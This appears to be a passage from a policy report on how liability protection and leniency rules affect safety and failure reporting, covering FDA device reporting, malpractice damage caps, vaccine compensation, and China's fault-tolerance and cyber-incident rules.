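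Falls of this size are hard to attribute to better design alone. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so they could not calculate injury rates. A device with 25 injuries among 2,500 patients has the same injury rate as one with 100 among 10,000, but produces 75% fewer reports. Litigation may well reduce sales, and doctors may stop using the device on their sickest patients. The falling share of serious reports is more informative because it doesn't depend directly on sales, but doctors' choice of patients could still affect it.

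Patents provide evidence that doesn't depend on injury reports. Across all the device patents in the study, 6.6% mentioned safety or technical problems. During litigation, the share of a company's patents that did so rose by 1.7 percentage points, then fell back once the litigation ended. Together with the injury data, this makes it plausible that lawsuits push companies towards safer designs, but it doesn't show how many injuries lawsuits prevent.

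### What secrecy costs

NASA and the FDA hid opposite things.

| Where the report goes | Can the regulator identify who failed? | Can users learn what happened? |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | No, except for accidents and crimes | Yes, if NASA publishes the report |
| Hidden device summaries | Yes | No |
| MAUDE | Yes | Yes, with the manufacturer's name |

NASA can remove names from reports without losing much, because a pilot can avoid a badly drawn chart or a dangerous approach without knowing who reported it. But a surgeon choosing between two staplers needs to know which company's stapler jammed. Removing the manufacturer's name from device reports would protect the company but make the reports much less useful.

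A ban on using reports as evidence does not solve the problem either. US law generally keeps mandatory device reports out of civil trials, but lawyers can still use them to decide whom to sue. To remove that threat completely, a regulator would have to hide the reports from the public, which would hide them from doctors as well as lawyers. Secrecy would also lose any safety improvements the lawsuits produce, though it would avoid the delays to new devices that litigation seems to cause.

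When failure reports are secret, safety also depends on how well the regulator uses them. In February 2019 FDA officials showed an advisory panel 476 reports from 2017 about a type of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports sagging organs. They did not mention nearly 12,000 other mesh reports that manufacturers had filed that year under an exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits, according to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports On Faulty Medical Devices*. The FDA said those reports contained too little detail to help. It later ordered the mesh off the market despite the omission, but the panel had to give its advice without knowing that the reports existed.

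### Summary reporting since 2019

The FDA kept a newer scheme, Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting. *FDA aims to clarify device malfunction summary reporting requirements* (Al-Faruque, 2022) reports that the agency tested the idea in 2015 and made it permanent in 2018 after negotiating with industry over fees. Makers of more than 5,500 types of device can summarise malfunctions every quarter instead of reporting each one within 30 days. They must still report deaths and serious injuries individually, and the summaries appear in MAUDE. Before the scheme began, Michael Carome of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that summaries could obscure the causes of malfunctions. The FDA replied that summaries would free its staff to concentrate on deaths and injuries.

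The scheme is still running in 2026. The FDA finalised its guidance in August 2024, and its *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* page explains how manufacturers can ask the agency to add more product types.

When the FDA closed the old programme, it did not promise to end the exemptions that allowed summary reports of injuries alleged in lawsuits or cases recorded in patient registries. Under the registry exemption, one company had reported as many as 347 deaths in a single filing. According to *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026), a study in *The BMJ* in November 2026 found that summary reporting had continued through exemptions that the FDA never made public.

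In that study, 11% of the summary reports wrongly stated that they described only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. That is few compared with the more than 2 million device reports the FDA receives each year, and the lack of detail is a bigger problem. In 57% of the summaries, the manufacturer identified no problem with the device or its use, so a surgeon reading one would learn that something had happened to a patient but not what to avoid.

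## Safety after device makers, drug makers and doctors gained protection from lawsuits

If lawsuits push device makers towards safer products, as Galasso and Luo found, protecting companies from lawsuits should make them less careful. Since the 1980s, US courts and legislatures have given full or partial protection to doctors and to makers of devices, vaccines and drugs. Studies of the results are the most direct tests available of this moral hazard.

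Laws that protect device makers, drug makers and doctors from lawsuits test only part of the case for leniency. A pilot has to report a mistake to get the FAA's waiver, but companies and doctors generally keep their immunity whether or not they tell anyone about a failure. These laws can therefore show how liability affects care, but not what a regulator would gain by requiring reports in exchange for immunity.

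Lawsuits are also rarely the only reason to be careful. Suppose a regulator insists on a minimum level of care, m, while the threat of lawsuits alone would lead a company to choose a level l. The company then takes

care = the larger of m and l

Immunity from lawsuits reduces care only if the threat of liability would lead to more care than the regulator requires, and it cannot push care below that required level. It should do little damage under a strict regulator and more under a lax one.

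### High-risk devices after 2008

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices, the riskiest, usually need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. For a Class II device, the maker usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most Class I devices need no review. Premarket approval costs a company $75m on average and Class II clearance $24m, according to an industry survey cited in *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025).

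In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during a heart procedure, and he sued its maker, Medtronic. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the catheter's premarket approval blocked his claims, because a state jury would in effect add safety requirements to the FDA's. Patients can still sue a company for breaking the FDA's requirements. The ruling does not protect makers of devices that reached the market through the easier Class II route.

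*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) examined whether companies took advantage of the ruling. It compared the change in approvals for high-risk product types with the change for low-risk types, where immunity was worth less. Approvals for high-risk types rose relative to those for low-risk types, which suggests that companies consider lawsuits when deciding which products to bring to market.

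However, approvals are a poor measure of care. More high-risk approvals could mean more dangerous products, or more treatments for very ill patients whom companies had avoided for fear of lawsuits. Each of these products had to pass the FDA's strictest review, so m remained high. The study shows that companies respond to immunity, but it does not show that patients suffered more injuries.

Doctors also changed how they used devices, which Gentry and McMichael consider consistent with liability moving from manufacturers to doctors. An injured patient who cannot sue the manufacturer may sue the surgeon instead. This could make surgeons choose devices more carefully, but they cannot redesign faulty ones.

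### Devices that lost their protection

Rogers studied the opposite change, in which device makers lost protection from lawsuits. In the 1990s, following a law passed by Congress, the FDA moved many established device types, including ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I. Their makers no longer needed clearance to sell new versions, but they also lost the substantial legal protection that Class II clearance gave at the time. Rogers used difference-in-differences to compare these device types with others that had similar safety records and did not change class.

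Reports of patients going to hospital because of the reclassified devices fell by 61–71% a year relative to the comparison group. Deaths appeared to fall by 40–70%, but this is less certain because each device type had averaged only 0.2 deaths a year. Device types became roughly twice as likely to have a new patent emphasising safety.

These companies became exposed to lawsuits at the same time as they escaped regulation, so more competition or freedom to redesign products, rather than the exposure to lawsuits, might have made devices safer. Two other reclassifications help to separate these explanations.

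| Reclassification | Review before sale | Protection from lawsuits | Serious events afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to Class II | Made lighter | Kept | No clear change, possibly more hospitalisations |
| Class II to Class I, 1990s | Removed | Lost | Large fall |
| Class II to Class I, 2015 | Removed | Already gone | No detectable change |

Serious events fell only when companies lost their protection, and they fell more at large companies than at small ones. This difference fits the explanation that liability improves safety, because a small company can escape a damages award larger than its assets by going bankrupt. After the 1990s changes, a growing share of claims against small device makers ended in bankruptcy.

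The main doubt is about the injury counts, which Rogers took from reports to the FDA. A company that has just lost its protection has a new reason not to file these reports, because lawyers can read them. Rogers replies that the FDA strictly enforces the duty to report serious events, and that the number of reports did not change after 2015. The second point is weaker than it looks, because companies affected in 2015 had already lost their protection and so had no new reason to hide anything. More persuasively, an earlier draft, Rogers (2023), found that recalls, which are hard to conceal, also fell after the 1990s change.

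The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The 2023 draft estimated that hospitalisations fell by 93–97%, far more than the later estimate. The counts also leave out reports filed through the FDA's hidden channel, so any reclassified device in that programme would look safer than it was. For 15 device types, Rogers could divide serious events by the number of medical procedures, and this rate also fell.

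These results fit the rule that a company takes the higher of two levels of care: the level regulation requires (m) and the level the threat of lawsuits induces (l). The Institute of Medicine had judged Class II review insufficient to assure safety, so m was low, and the threat of lawsuits could raise care above it.

These findings may not apply to new technologies. Rogers found that reclassification worked better for older devices, and estimated that moving a device from Class II to Class I improves safety once the device type is about 63 years old, while moving one from Class III to Class II does so after about 30 years. Companies do not yet know how a new technology fails, so even if they fear lawsuits, they have trouble directing their efforts to the right problem.

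### Vaccines

Between 1980 and 1986, people who blamed vaccines for injuries sought $3.6bn in damages from US manufacturers. Many cases concerned the whooping cough component of DTP, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Congress feared that companies would stop making vaccines, so in 1986 it passed a law that moved most claims out of the ordinary courts.

Since October 1988, a person injured by a vaccine has had to apply to the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program before suing the manufacturer. A tax on vaccines funds the programme, and applicants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. If the injury appears on an official list and began within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. People who reject the programme's decision can still sue, but only on limited grounds. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*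 (2011), the subject of the Congressional Research Service's *The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act and Preemption*, the Supreme Court held that they cannot argue that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

The tax on vaccines does little to replace the incentive that lawsuits gave manufacturers to make them safer. Until 1998, the tax reflected the expected cost of injuries from each type of vaccine, so it added $4.56 to the price of a dose of DTP but $0.06 to the version without the whooping cough component. A manufacturer that made its DTP safer than a competitor's still paid the same $4.56. Since 1998, the tax has been $0.75 for each disease that a dose protects against, regardless of the vaccine's risk.

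Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, looked for effects on prices and safety. The inflation-adjusted, pre-tax price of DTP fell by 34% between 1988 and 1995, while the price of the version without the whooping cough component rose slightly. This is good evidence that the law reduced manufacturers' costs.

The safety evidence is much weaker. The economists compared five childhood vaccines introduced before the scheme with eight introduced after it, using reports of adverse events between 1990 and 2006. The older vaccines averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 children and the newer ones 9.3. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few vaccines, the data are also compatible with the newer ones averaging a third more reports.

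A bigger problem is that the vaccines protect against different diseases, so their rates of side effects could differ for reasons unrelated to the law. The reporting system also began in 1990, which rules out a comparison with the years before the scheme. People can report an event without establishing that a vaccine caused it.

One pair of vaccines shows how unreliable the measure is. DTaP, a safer replacement for DTP, had 8.4 reports per 100,000 children, compared with 4.4 for DTP. The DTP rate seems too low, because the calculation appears to divide DTP reports by a population that includes children who reached vaccination age after DTaP had replaced it. DTaP does show that a safer design can reach the market without the threat of lawsuits over the new product, although the earlier wave of DTP lawsuits may have encouraged companies to develop it.

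Philipson and colleagues conclude that the scheme lowered prices without making vaccines less safe. They argue that FDA standards already require more care than lawsuits would produce, and note that companies seldom run more clinical trials than the FDA demands. This could plausibly make immunity less harmful for vaccines than for Class II devices, but the adverse event data are too crude to confirm it.

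### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court did not extend the protection in *Riegel* to prescription drugs, and allowed a patient to sue over an inadequate warning even though the FDA had approved the label. But from 1996 until a repeal took effect in 2024, Michigan law protected manufacturers from most lawsuits over FDA-approved drugs, provided that the drug and its label complied with the approval. The law generally prevented Michigan patients from suing Merck over its painkiller Vioxx before the company set up a $4.85bn fund in 2007 for people who had suffered heart attacks or strokes while taking the drug.

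Michigan's law also had something close to a reporting condition. A company lost its immunity if it had withheld or misrepresented information that the FDA required and that would have kept the drug off the market. In 2004 a federal appeals court weakened this condition by holding that patients could rely on it only if the FDA itself had found fraud, so a company that successfully hid a danger from the FDA would have kept its immunity.

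Even a careful comparison of Michigan with other states could show little about whether the immunity made drugs less safe. Michigan has about 3% of the US population, and companies sell the same pills nationwide. A company that cut back on safety testing would still have faced lawsuits in the rest of the country. Drug withdrawals are usually national, so a dangerous drug would leave pharmacies in Michigan and other states at the same time.

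### Caps on damages for doctors

Doctors treat patients in one state at a time, so state laws provide a better test of their behaviour. Many states cap non-economic damages, which compensate for pain and suffering, but patients can still recover their medical bills and lost earnings in full. A cap is therefore a partial immunity, but it can have a large effect because non-economic damages make up more than half of a typical malpractice award.

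A cap can also prevent cases from starting. Suppose a retired patient has $100,000 in medical bills and a jury would award another $900,000 for suffering. A lawyer who takes a third of the award would earn about $333,000. Under Texas's $250,000 cap on damages for suffering, the lawyer would earn about $117,000 and might decline the case. *Tort Reform Is Associated with Significant Increases in Texas Physicians*, written by surgeons, reports that the risk of a malpractice lawsuit in their own practice fell fivefold after Texas passed its 2003 reforms.

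Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas introduced caps on malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. According to Nora Freeman Engstrom's 2015 Jotwell review of a draft of the paper, they compared these five states with 26 that had no cap during the period. They measured harm with Patient Safety Indicators, which use billing records to identify injuries that good hospital care can often prevent.

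In the draft, a broad range of these injuries rose by 10–15% relative to the states without caps. Most were not serious enough to kill the patient, and the increase was gradual. A later draft, quoted by the Center for Justice & Democracy's *Medical Malpractice “Caps” Can Harm Patient Safety and Increase Health Care Costs*, suggests that hospitals slowly relaxed their standards or failed to reinforce them. That would fit moral hazard in a large organisation, where a cap might influence decisions about training and staffing without changing how a surgeon operates.

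The result is surprising because careless doctors pay so little for their mistakes. Engstrom notes that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six valid claims brings no payment. That means only about 17 in every 1,000 such patients receive anything. Insurance normally covers the award, and a doctor's premium usually does not depend on their own record. But doctors cannot insure against stress, lost time or a damaged reputation. About 31% of US physicians have been sued during their careers, so the threat is real to them even though most negligence goes unpunished.

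Something other than the caps may have changed in the five states, as Zabinski and Black acknowledge. But it would have had to affect all five at about the same time without affecting the other 26, so this objection is less serious than it would be for a study of one state.

The billing records are a greater concern, because staff who feared lawsuits less may have recorded a larger share of injuries. A hospital that recorded 60% of its preventable injuries before a cap and 67% afterwards would show a 12% increase, within the range Zabinski and Black found, even if care had not changed. Hospitals also use these records to get paid, so fear of lawsuits probably has a limited effect on them, but the study cannot rule out a change in recording.

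Later court decisions made it possible to test this result. The supreme courts of Georgia and Florida struck down their states' caps in 2010 and 2017, respectively, according to NABIP's *medical malpractice cap*, a list compiled by an insurance trade association. Illinois's cap was also struck down in 2010, according to the MPL Association's *State Enactments with Citations* (2026). If caps had made hospitals less careful, preventable injuries in those states should have fallen again once the caps were gone. A gradual trend that happened to begin around the same time as the caps would probably not have reversed then.

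### Why other malpractice studies disagree

Most other research has found that caps on malpractice damages have little effect on the quality of care. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2015) used national surveys to track cancer screening, injuries to mothers during childbirth, hospital admissions that better outpatient care could have avoided, and hospital deaths from conditions such as heart attacks. Caps had almost no effect on any of these, and the margins of error were narrow enough to make large effects unlikely.

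Frakes and Jena's research does not directly contradict Zabinski and Black's. Their hospital data end in 2005, so they contain hardly any evidence about caps introduced between 2003 and 2005, especially if care declined gradually. Several of their measures concern deaths or routine care, while Zabinski and Black found an increase in non-fatal injuries. Infections could become slightly more common at a hospital without visibly affecting cancer screening or deaths from heart attacks.

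Frakes and Jena offer another explanation. Courts usually judge a doctor against the customary practice of other doctors. A cap on damages reduces the penalty for falling below that standard, but most doctors already meet it, so the average quality of care may barely change. Frakes and Jena compare caps to lower speeding fines, and a change in the standard to a change in the speed limit.

They tested this by studying about 16 states that switched from judging doctors against local practice to judging them against national practice. Quality rose substantially towards the national level in states where it had been low and the new rule required better care. It did not fall in states where it had been high, even though the new rule permitted worse care. Doctors who had learned to provide good care apparently kept doing so when the law no longer required it. This is evidence that liability can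 improve care and that reducing it does not necessarily undo the improvement.

Childbirth studies add to the evidence that the design of tort reform (laws that limit lawsuits) matters. Currie and MacLeod found that caps on damages increased complications of labour and delivery in some of their analyses, according to Healthcare Economist's *Tort reform and birth outcomes* (2008). Reforms to joint and several liability reduced complications. Joint and several liability lets a patient collect the whole award from any defendant found responsible, often the hospital because it has the most money. Limiting each defendant's bill to its own share of the blame can therefore make a careless doctor pay more. These results fit the idea that doctors take more care when they bear more of the cost.

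The most extreme reduction in liability was in US military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue for negligent care but their family members could. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared the two groups. They also studied patients affected by the closure of some base hospitals, which sent active-duty personnel to civilian hospitals where they could sue. Immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Doctors also ordered fewer diagnostic procedures for patients who could not sue.

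This is strong evidence that doctors order some tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. It is weaker evidence about moral hazard, because family members who sue a military hospital sue the government, not the doctor, so doctors had little personal liability for either group. A hospital also cannot easily maintain two standards of hygiene or staffing for patients on the same ward. If the risk of lawsuits from family members kept the whole hospital careful, active-duty patients would have benefited too, and the comparison would have missed that effect.

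Reviews of the wider research tend to find no effect. A 2020 review in *JAMA* by Michelle Mello and colleagues found that most studies showed no association between liability risk and the quality of care. Frakes co-wrote the review, so it is not fully independent of his own two studies. In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on non-economic damages reduced the use of many services without generally harming patients. A hospital association funded their work.

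Courtemanche and Garuccio warn that a study may find no effect because there is none or because its data are too imprecise to detect one. Imprecision is a bigger problem for studies of safety than of spending, because caps affect spending on every patient, while preventable injuries are uncommon and a 10% increase in them is hard to see in a measure such as overall deaths. Many of the older studies also predate the discovery that standard difference-in-differences methods can give biased estimates when states change their laws in different years.

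The evidence therefore suggests that caps have little or no effect on deaths and routine care, but it does not rule out a moderate effect on non-fatal injuries. Complete immunity could have a larger effect in civilian hospitals, since caps leave much of a doctor's liability in place.

### Hospitals that disclose errors and offer payment

Doctors have long argued that fear of lawsuits makes them hide mistakes. Some US hospitals have tried to encourage candour without a change in the law. When a patient suffers an unexpected injury, the hospital investigates, tells the patient what happened and, if the care was substandard, apologises and offers payment. Patients can still reject the offer and sue.

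The University of Michigan's hospitals adopted this approach in 2001. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared claims before and after the programme was fully in place. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits or stays, a drop of 36%, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75, a drop of 65%. Costs fell too, and cases took less time to resolve. The study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were declining across Michigan during the later years, so the programme probably does not account for the whole decline. Still, the hospitals told patients about errors they might never have discovered, without the surge in lawsuits that many doctors would have predicted.

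Bruce Lambert and colleagues (2016) found that after a similar programme began at the University of Illinois Hospital in Chicago, staff filed nearly twice as many incident reports and the number of claims halved. Most of the rise in reports probably came from staff being more willing to report, since mistakes are unlikely to have doubled while claims halved. The programme also included training and safety improvements, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from disclosure and payment.

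These results weaken the argument that organisations need immunity from lawsuits to be candid. They do not show that fewer patients were injured, because claims can fall when patients receive an explanation and a fair offer, even if care is no better. The hospitals also chose to take part, so they may have been unusually committed to safety.

Many of the doctors also had some protection, because the University of Michigan employed them and insured itself. The hospital paid when a doctor admitted an honest error, so doctors had less reason to hide injuries and the hospital still had a financial reason to prevent them. An independent surgeon who buys insurance and competes for patients would risk more by making the same admission.

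## China's fault-tolerance rules and their record

Most of the rules described so far exist to make people admit failures. China's leaders adopted theirs because some officials had stopped making decisions. The policy, officially called fault tolerance (*rongcuo*), excuses good-faith efforts that go wrong and was meant to get those officials working again. Similar rules now cover researchers and companies, but few require anyone to report a failure.

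### Officials who stopped deciding

President Xi Jinping's long campaign against corruption made officials cautious, because a decision that turned out badly could end a career. *When Mistakes Need a Manual*, a commentary in The Diplomat that is sceptical of the rules, describes a freeze across the whole bureaucracy, in which even middle-ranking officials were too worried about missteps to decide anything. The Communist Party's own account is milder. In 2018 an official from its Organization Department, which manages appointments, said that stricter discipline had curbed reckless conduct but that a small number of officials now did nothing or acted slowly. Neither account gives figures, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

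The official was explaining new guidance from the Party's central leadership. Xiamen University's *Theory Study Reference for Party Branches* (2018) reprints both the guidance and the interview. Local governments had already experimented with fault tolerance, but this guidance was the centre's first formal provision for it.

The guidance is aimed at officials who don't want to act, those who lack the ability and those who don't dare. Fault tolerance helps mainly the last group. For the others, the guidance provides for training, better pay, promotion for people who get results, and demotion or removal for people who avoid responsibility. If Chinese officials became bolder after 2018, fault tolerance would be only one of several possible reasons.

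### The three distinctions

At the centre of the guidance are Xi's "three distinctions" between mistakes that superiors should tolerate and violations that they should punish.

| Tolerate | Punish |
|---|---|
| Mistakes made through inexperience while trying out a reform | Knowing violations of law or Party discipline |
| Mistakes in an experiment that no clear rule restricts | Carrying on after an explicit ban |
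| Unintentional errors made to promote development | Violations for private gain |

All three depend mainly on what officials knew and why they acted, and none mentions gross negligence. An official who took a terrible risk out of inexperience, in an area without rules and for the public's benefit, could therefore qualify for tolerance under all three.

Whoever judges the case must also consider the official's motive and attitude, the circumstances, the procedure followed, the nature and gravity of the mistake, its consequences, and whether the official recovered any losses. The guidance doesn't explain how to weigh these factors against one another. It calls on officials to correct their mistakes and take remedial measures, but doesn't require them to have reported the mistakes to receive leniency. Officials who receive leniency should still get a fair assessment when considered for promotion.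 The guidance also warns against using fault tolerance as a "protective umbrella" for violations of law or discipline.

Later local documents repeat the three distinctions and adapt them to particular settings. The Inner Mongolia Audit Department's *Measures for Fault Tolerance in Audit Supervision* (2024) let government auditors reduce or waive the liability of the bodies they audit. The Yunnan Department of Commerce's draft *Measures for Fault Tolerance and Correction*, written for a free trade zone, comes closer to the idea of honest failure because it requires officials to have acted diligently, prudently and without bad intent.

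Serious accidents apparently fall outside the scheme. Yan Zhen, a lawyer in Nanjing, told China Daily that officials cannot claim fault tolerance for breaking the law or Party discipline. Yan said they also cannot claim it for lawful conduct that leads to a serious safety incident, severe pollution or a major public incident (Cang, 2025, *Official in Jiangsu empowered by 'fault tolerance'*).

### An excused violation in Huai'an

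Cang's article describes how an official, identified only by the surname Xie, let a construction project in the city of Huai'an go ahead before it had passed a safety inspection. The project, an industrial park with a logistics base, was a city priority for 2023. That June, the construction company applied for a civil air defence inspection, which concerns protecting people from air attack. The company could not get approval through the standard process because the project's second phase lacked some of the required technical indicators.

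Xie proposed approving the project in phases if the company promised to fix the deficiencies later. The first phase then received its construction permit, which brought the project forward by three months and saved the company more than 2 million yuan (about $279,000). The inspection was complete by September.

The district's discipline inspection commission, the Party body that investigates officials, concluded that Xie had violated regulations. It excused the violation because Xie had meant to speed up an important project, the company had since provided the missing material, and there was no evidence of personal gain. Xie then received a promotion.

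This doesn't fit the usual meaning of an honest failure, because Xie deliberately bypassed the procedure rather than misreading it or carrying it out badly. The case resembles the corner-cutting Hudson found among workers who believed their employer wanted the job done. It also seems to conflict with Yan's statement that fault tolerance doesn't cover violations of the law. Presumably the commission considered the regulations Xie broke less binding than a law, or cared more about the motive.

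The decision had measurable benefits, but Cang gives no estimate of the risk. If the missing indicators had later revealed a flaw, Xie would have had to choose between halting a project already under construction and accepting worse protection. The commission's stated reasons mention no report from Xie, so the case does not show leniency bringing a hidden danger to light. Other officials could reasonably conclude from it that relaxing a safety check for a priority project can advance their careers if nothing goes wrong.

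Huai'an has since issued guidelines for reporting risks in critical areas of work, which might work better. One of its districts, Hongze, listed 17 types of situation for officials to report. If an official describes a risk before acting, a superior can judge the decision without knowing how it turned out. Unlike forgiveness afterwards, such reports could also reveal dangers before anyone gets hurt.

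### Research that ends in failure

Article 68 of China's Science and Technology Progress Law, whose current version took effect in January 2022, exempts researchers from liability for not completing a highly exploratory, high-risk project if the original records and other evidence show that they worked diligently. Article 97 covers the people in charge of universities, research institutes and companies founded with public money. They are not held responsible for mistaken decisions about research, or about turning it into products, if they took reasonable care, supervised properly and made no illegal gains.

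In the economic models, leniency for careful people works only if somebody can recognise carelessness. Using original records is a practical way to do this, because a laboratory notebook is written before the outcome is known and hindsight cannot change it. However, records are better evidence that a researcher did the work than that the researcher did it well. A rule that rewards documentation may also lead researchers to document more without taking more care.

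Cities have turned the national law into more detailed tests. In July 2025 Shenzhen published trial guidelines on "Tolerance for Innovation Failure and Due Diligence Assessment", according to Shenzhen Government Online's *Gazette of the People's Government of SZ Municipality (No.22, 2025)*. Under the Guangzhou government's *Guidelines on Exemption for Diligence in Commercialising Research*, people who commercialise publicly funded research count as diligent if they followed the required collective decision-making procedure, took reasonable care and fulfilled their supervisory duties.

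These conditions are easier to check than Xie's motives, because an investigator can find out whether a committee met and whether a manager reviewed the project. But a committee can approve a bad plan, and managers may start holding meetings mainly to protect themselves. The requirement of reasonable care is supposed to prevent this, but applying it requires the kind of judgement that made Captain Merrell's case so hard to decide.

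Guangzhou's guidelines contain something like a reporting condition. One situation they cover is a researcher promptly telling the employer about a research result, but this informs the employer of an invention rather than an accident.

The Dongguan Science and Technology Bureau's draft *Guidelines on Fault Tolerance in Scientific and Technological Innovation* distinguish bold exploration that falls short from fraud, slackness and self-interest. They cover publicly funded work and propose monitoring projects and issuing warnings while the projects are under way.

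All these rules mainly excuse research that does not produce what its funders hoped for. A cancer drug that fails in the laboratory wastes money but hurts nobody, and if funders punished every such failure, scientists would propose only projects that were likely to succeed. A laboratory leak is a different kind of failure because it can hurt people. The national law separately bans research that endangers public safety or human health, and anyone who causes damage by breaking the law remains liable. We could therefore learn little about laboratory safety from evidence that tolerance made scientists more inventive.

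### First violations by companies

Companies get their leniency from ordinary administrative law, mainly the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Administrative Penalty Law* (2021), which applies to regulators nationwide. Its Articles 32 and 33 treat four situations differently.

| Situation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The violation was minor, the company corrected it promptly and it did no harm | No penalty |
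| It was the company's first violation, the harm was slight and the company corrected it promptly | The regulator may waive the penalty |
| The company proves that it was not at fault | No penalty, unless another law provides otherwise |
| The company confesses to a violation that the regulator did not know about | The regulator must give a lighter or reduced penalty |

The second row lists a first-failure waiver. A company can claim it even after an inspector has caught the violation, because Article 33 does not require a confession. A pilot, by contrast, loses the FAA's waiver by failing to report on time.

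Such a waiver does little to encourage reporting. In the earlier worked example, a company with a 20% chance of getting caught stayed silent when confession only halved its fine. If the fine is 100,000 yuan, silence costs the company 20,000 yuan on average and confession costs 50,000. If regulators waive the fine for half of all first violations, whether or not the company confessed, both average costs are halved, to 10,000 and 25,000 yuan. The company still stays silent, and it now has less reason to avoid the violation. Only a larger discount for confession would lead it to confess, and Article 32 requires a discount but doesn't specify its size.

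Time limits also affect whether a company confesses. A company generally escapes any penalty if regulators do not discover the violation within two years. The limit rises to five years if the violation endangered life, health or financial security and had harmful consequences. If regulators have a 10% chance each year of discovering a hidden violation, the chance of discovery is 19% over two years and 41% over five. Because silence is riskier under the longer limit, a smaller reduction in the penalty can persuade a company to confess to a harmful violation. Waiting is more attractive for ordinary violations, including many near misses, because the two-year limit applies.

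The law's requirement of prompt correction is more promising for safety. A shop that replaces a faulty gas fitting to avoid a fine has removed a danger, even if no one reported the fault. The law also limits the damage leniency can do. Paying a penalty does not release a company from compensating anyone it has harmed, and regulators must refer suspected crimes for prosecution.

Local regulators decide what counts as minor or slight. In 2023 the market regulators of the Yangtze Delta region (Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui) agreed on common standards. Miao (2026), in *China's Yangtze River Delta Region Updates Leniency Rules to Boost Business Environment*, reports that a revised version took effect on 1 February 2026, with 26 provisions, up from 19. The revised version gives more detail on confessing to violations that regulators do not know about and on reducing the harm a violation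 has caused.

Since 2023 regulators in the region have waived more than 500 million yuan in fines across 18,200 minor cases. The average was about 27,000 yuan ($3,900), which suggests they mostly forgave small businesses or small violations. The revised rules also tell regulators to give new industries such as artificial intelligence "ample room for growth", in Miao's summary. Regulators should be cautious about leniency where intentional misconduct or gross negligence has caused harm.

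### Drugs and medical devices

China applies the same first-violation waiver to drugs and medical devices, where a small lapse can injure many people. The National Medical Products Administration's *Rules on Penalty Discretion in Drug Regulation* (2024) cover drugs, vaccines, devices and cosmetics. Provincial regulators then list the violations that qualify.

In Fujian province, the Medical Products Administration's *Four Lists for Enforcement Discretion* (2025) allows a waiver only if a company meets every condition beside the relevant entry and there is no aggravating factor. Officials use the national rules' definition of a first violation. They must guide companies that receive a waiver towards compliance and urge them to set up a system for preventing violations.

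These lists can make leniency more predictable than a general promise to consider the circumstances would. They also keep an inspector from forgiving a dangerous violation just because the company has a clean record. Their weakness is that they still depend on how much harm the violation caused. A pharmacy that stores a medicine at the wrong temperature may do little harm only because few customers bought it that week.

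The waiver does not mean that China has become lenient about drug safety in general. The government revised its main drug regulations, the State Council's *Regulations for Implementing the Drug Administration Law* (2026), in January 2026, and they took effect on 15 May. Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter*, a law firm's briefing, describes the revised liability provisions as raising the cost of violations. The revision also offers faster approval for some medicines. A pharmacy in Fujian can still escape a fine for a first, minor lapse.

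If drug safety improved after May 2026, it would be hard to tell whether higher penalties, closer supervision or something else was responsible. The waiver's effect would be even harder to detect, because it covers violations that officials already consider minor.

### Leniency for reporting a cyber incident

China's cybersecurity rules come much closer to the bargain that pilots have with the FAA. Since 1 November 2025, organisations that run networks in China have had to tell the government about any incident in the top three of four grades of severity. Incidents include human errors, software defects and hardware failures as well as attacks.

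Operators of critical infrastructure must report an incident within one hour, central government bodies within two, and everyone else within four, according to China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English translation of the rules. An operator that cannot yet explain the cause may send basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. It must send a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident.

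Section 11 offers operators an exemption from penalties, or a reduction, if they took appropriate measures and complied with the reporting rules. It covers the responsible individuals as well as the organisation. The regulator's explanation, in Huanqiu's *Questions and Answers on the Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025), is slightly stricter. The operator must have had reasonable and necessary protection in place, effectively reduced the harm and reported on time. The regulator then "may" be lenient, but does not have to be.

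An operator that reports late, leaves things out or lies faces heavier penalties if this causes major harm. In terms of the economic models, China has lowered the fine for a reported failure and raised the fine for some hidden ones. The higher fine encourages reporting without weakening the incentive to be careful. The condition about protective measures also limits moral hazard, because an operator that neglected its security cannot earn leniency just by reporting.

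The rules leave operators unsure whether they will be treated leniently and give them reason to distrust the authorities. An operator must decide within four hours whether to report, but it won't know until much later whether the regulator will consider its protective measures reasonable. The operator also identifies itself, and its final analysis must cover who was responsible. Those reports go to the authorities that can punish it and, for critical infrastructure, to the police as well. Similar distrust helped cause the FAA's own reporting programme to fail in 1975. The comparison is imperfect because China's reports are compulsory, but an operator with the same fears could report late, describe the incident vaguely or grade it as too minor to report.

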